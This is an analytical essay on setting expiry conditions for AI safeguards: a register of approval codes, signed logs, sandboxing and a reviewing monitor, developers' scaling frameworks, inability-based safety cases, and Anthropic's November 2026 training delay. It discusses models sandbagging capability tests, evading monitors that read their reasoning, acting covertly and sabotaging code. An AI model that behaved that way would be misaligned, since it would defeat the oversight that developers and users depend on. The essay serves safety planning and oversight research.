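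| Safeguard | Assumption | Evidence | Last tested | Expiry condition | Replacement | Action if none exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval code | The code is random and the agent has not seen it | A proof, and an inspection of the code generator and its connection | 1 December | A current code turns up anywhere the agent can read | Codes sent under a key installed by hand | An engineer releases code in person at the server |
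| Signed log | Nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a 256-bit elliptic curve | Published attacks and official advice | 5 December | An official body advises users to move off the curve | SLH-DSA signatures | Give every new log head to the auditor at once |
| Sandbox | Every part of the trusted base works | A connection test before each run, and a supervised search for flaws by the newest agent | 4 December | The agent reaches anything outside, or a known flaw stays unrepaired for a week | A new virtual machine with separate network controls | Suspend the agent's work |
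| Reviewing model | It recognises harmful code of the kind that this agent can write | It caught 95 of 100 planted changes, with a margin of 12 points | 15 November | It catches fewer than 90, its margin falls below 9 points, or the agent or its tools change | A stronger monitor, already on trial | Engineers read every change, or the company returns to the previous agent |

The log's expiry condition was met on 2 December, when the US government called for adoption of the post-quantum standards. That call is advice to move off elliptic curves, so the company should start signing with SLH-DSA. It does not need to know what the AI models found or whether the rumour is true. The main benefit of fixing a condition in advance is that the company can act without first settling an argument about secret evidence.

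Each test date should also be an expiry date. If the company has not retested the reviewing model by 15 February, the row lapses and the last column applies. Without an expiry date, a busy team can keep relying on a safeguard by never testing it. Someone who is not responsible for delivering the software should decide whether a condition has been met.

Any threshold will sometimes give the wrong result, because test scores vary by chance. If a monitor must catch at least 90 of 100 planted changes to pass, one that catches 95% of harmful changes on average will fail about one test in a hundred, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. But a monitor whose true rate has dropped to 85% will still pass about one time in ten. With 400 planted changes and the same 90% threshold, that chance falls below one in 200, so the company needs the larger test if it wants to rely on the threshold.

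### What the developers' frameworks require

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that work partly like this register. They list abilities that would make a model dangerous, and state when the developer will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025.

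| | Thresholds | When the developer reassesses | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known types of chemical and biological weapons; help with novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable public models and for riskier internal ones | Planned safeguards for each threshold, a published judgement of risks and benefits, and a delay in some circumstances |
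| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | New frontier models, large gains in agents' ability, and major changes in how a model is used | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical until suitable safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and, more tentatively, a model's ability to undermine control | Regular tests, with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level | A response plan, and a safety case before external launch |

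Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most exact. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. If computing and better methods together normally make training nine times more effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in one year. The definition also covers a doubling that the company expects, so it does not have to measure one first.

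Both parts of that definition mattered in November. METR had spent months examining how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed too. Five days after the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says the model does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because one concerns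 a single model and the other concerns the company's overall rate of progress.

However, an outsider can't check the decision. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who saw that evidence, were still very uncertain about how to interpret it. The number of planted changes caught is a far better expiry condition than a rate of progress, because people can agree on that number.

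The required response has also become less strict, and it now depends partly on what other companies do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, published in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

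Keeping to a test schedule has also been difficult. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It then extended the interval to six months so testers would not have to rush. It also found that tests in one area were not designed to show that a safety buffer was as large as the policy required, and that its methods could not predict such buffers with confidence. The three-day delay did no harm, but the longer interval doubles *x* for every safeguard that depends on the result.

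Unlike the register, the frameworks mostly set thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous enough to need better safeguards, and they cover less about when an existing safeguard has stopped working. But Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss how effective each safeguard is and describe any changes. The company also set itself the goal of an automated system that finds ways past its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. A system like this can retest a filter whenever the filter or the model changes, which shortens *x*.

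### Safety cases from inability

When a model is weak, its developer can argue that it could not cause severe harm even if it tried. This argument, called a safety case from inability, is that a certain kind of severe harm requires a particular ability, that a model with that ability would show it in the developer's tests, and that this model did not. While the argument holds, it is attractive because it needs no assumption about what the model wants or whether a monitor would catch it.

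It lapses because the same test result means less for a stronger model. Suppose developers think that one model in ten at some stage of progress has the dangerous ability, and that the test reveals it in 90% of the models that have it, with no false alarms. If a model passes, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%.

In the next generation, half of all models might have the ability. If the same test again finds no sign of it, the chance that the model has it anyway is 9%. If the newer models also detect the test and underperform, so that it reveals the ability only half the time, the chance rises to 33%.

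Anthropic described reaching this stage in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold that then applied to AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without waiting for a test to show that the threshold had been crossed. This is a sensible way to handle a weakening argument, because the developer starts work on a replacement while the argument is still believable.

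The next argument is usually that the model might be able to do harm, but safeguards would stop it or it has no inclination to try. In its policy, Anthropic expects early safety cases about sabotage to rely heavily on limited capability, and later ones to combine restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about the model's inclinations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is partway between the two. It claims first that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then that hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Its stated limitations include the possibility that the models are better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

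A safety case that relies on monitoring has to lapse on different evidence from one that relies on the model being unable to cause serious harm. If the monitor reads the model's reasoning text, the case should lapse when the model can control that text well enough to evade the monitor, even if its results on every test of dangerous ability are unchanged.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can hold back dangerous models. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and they would end up approving a bad model. Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be slower than the driver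 thinks. This is the same problem that Mosca's inequality describes, and setting an expiry condition well short of failure partly addresses it. The concern about auditors is harder to address, because numerical conditions help only where somebody has found a number that tracks the danger.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed the main training of its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key paragraph. The delay is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in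 new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would extend it if necessary.

As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these steps achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians, all of them very uncertain:

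| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay has a net effect of only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues during it. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing would gain about a year.

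Those estimates measure how much the delay changes *z* for the world, not what it does for the new model's own safeguards. If Anthropic needs six weeks to finish protecting the weights, the delay means the protection is ready before there are any weights to steal, which is a real gain even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. It is harder to judge whether six weeks is enough, because the paragraph announcing the delay gives a purpose and a minimum length but doesn't specify what measurement would end it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just the natural gap between two training runs, and outsiders have no way to tell.

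Fourteen days is also short compared with the time people have needed to notice trouble. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins during tests went unnoticed for about six months. Two weeks gives testers time to run the checks they already have, but probably not to discover that a check has stopped working.

### When no successor is ready

The strongest reason to doubt that any of this carries over to AI oversight is that cryptographers usually have something to switch to. SHA-2 was four years old when SHA-1 began to fail, and NIST had standardised its main post-quantum schemes two years before the disclosures of December 2026. A company may have no better monitor to use if the reviewing model fails its test, and methods that read a model's internal activations are not yet good enough to replace the agent's reasoning text if that text stops being informative. If the register's replacement column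 is empty, the company might learn only that it is in trouble.

The objection is right that replacements are missing, but cryptographers could face the same problem. If secure key agreement turned out to be impossible, people would have to carry keys by hand, which is so inconvenient that they would protect fewer secrets. When a safeguard has no replacement, its users can still rely on it for less.

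The company could narrow the agent's use by keeping it away from billing code and passwords and giving it mainly tasks whose results a program can check completely. Developers also restrict use on a larger scale. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Narrower use limits the harm a failure can cause but does not address the failure. Pausing general release also leaves a developer's own staff using the most capable models inside the company, which is where Anthropic, in its policy, expects the risk of sabotage to arise first.

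Another response is to give the agent less autonomy. Engineers could read every change before it takes effect. At 10,000 changes a month and ten minutes each, this would take almost 1,700 hours, or about ten full-time engineers, so the company would probably have to cut the agent's output. One engineer could review 1,000 changes a month. This works only if the engineer can recognise what the monitor missed. If the agent writes flaws too subtle for either of them, the company should go back to the previous agent, whose work the monitor could still judge. Going back lowers productivity somewhat but requires no new science. Cryptographers don't have this option, because they can't make attackers return to older methods.

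A pause is the last resort, and its consequences depend on who pauses. The company can stop using its agent for a month, and its engineers will write the code themselves. For frontier developers, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits would be lost. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland disagrees. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far more than the United States' lead over China, so American developers should pause soon and use the time to seek an international agreement. If no agreement is possible, he would resume as slowly as the competition allows.

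They disagree mostly about *y*, the time it takes to build oversight that works for much more capable systems. A series of short delays may be enough if that takes a year or two, but if it takes a decade, no delay that one company can sustain will satisfy Mosca's inequality, and only an agreement among competitors could. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. Until somebody does, Westover would prefer a fixed lag, such as a rule that no model less than six months old may be used for AI research, to case-by-case judgement. Such a rule would hold back safe models as well as dangerous ones, but it would take effect without anyone first having to prove that something had gone wrong, just as a website's certificate expires on a set date.
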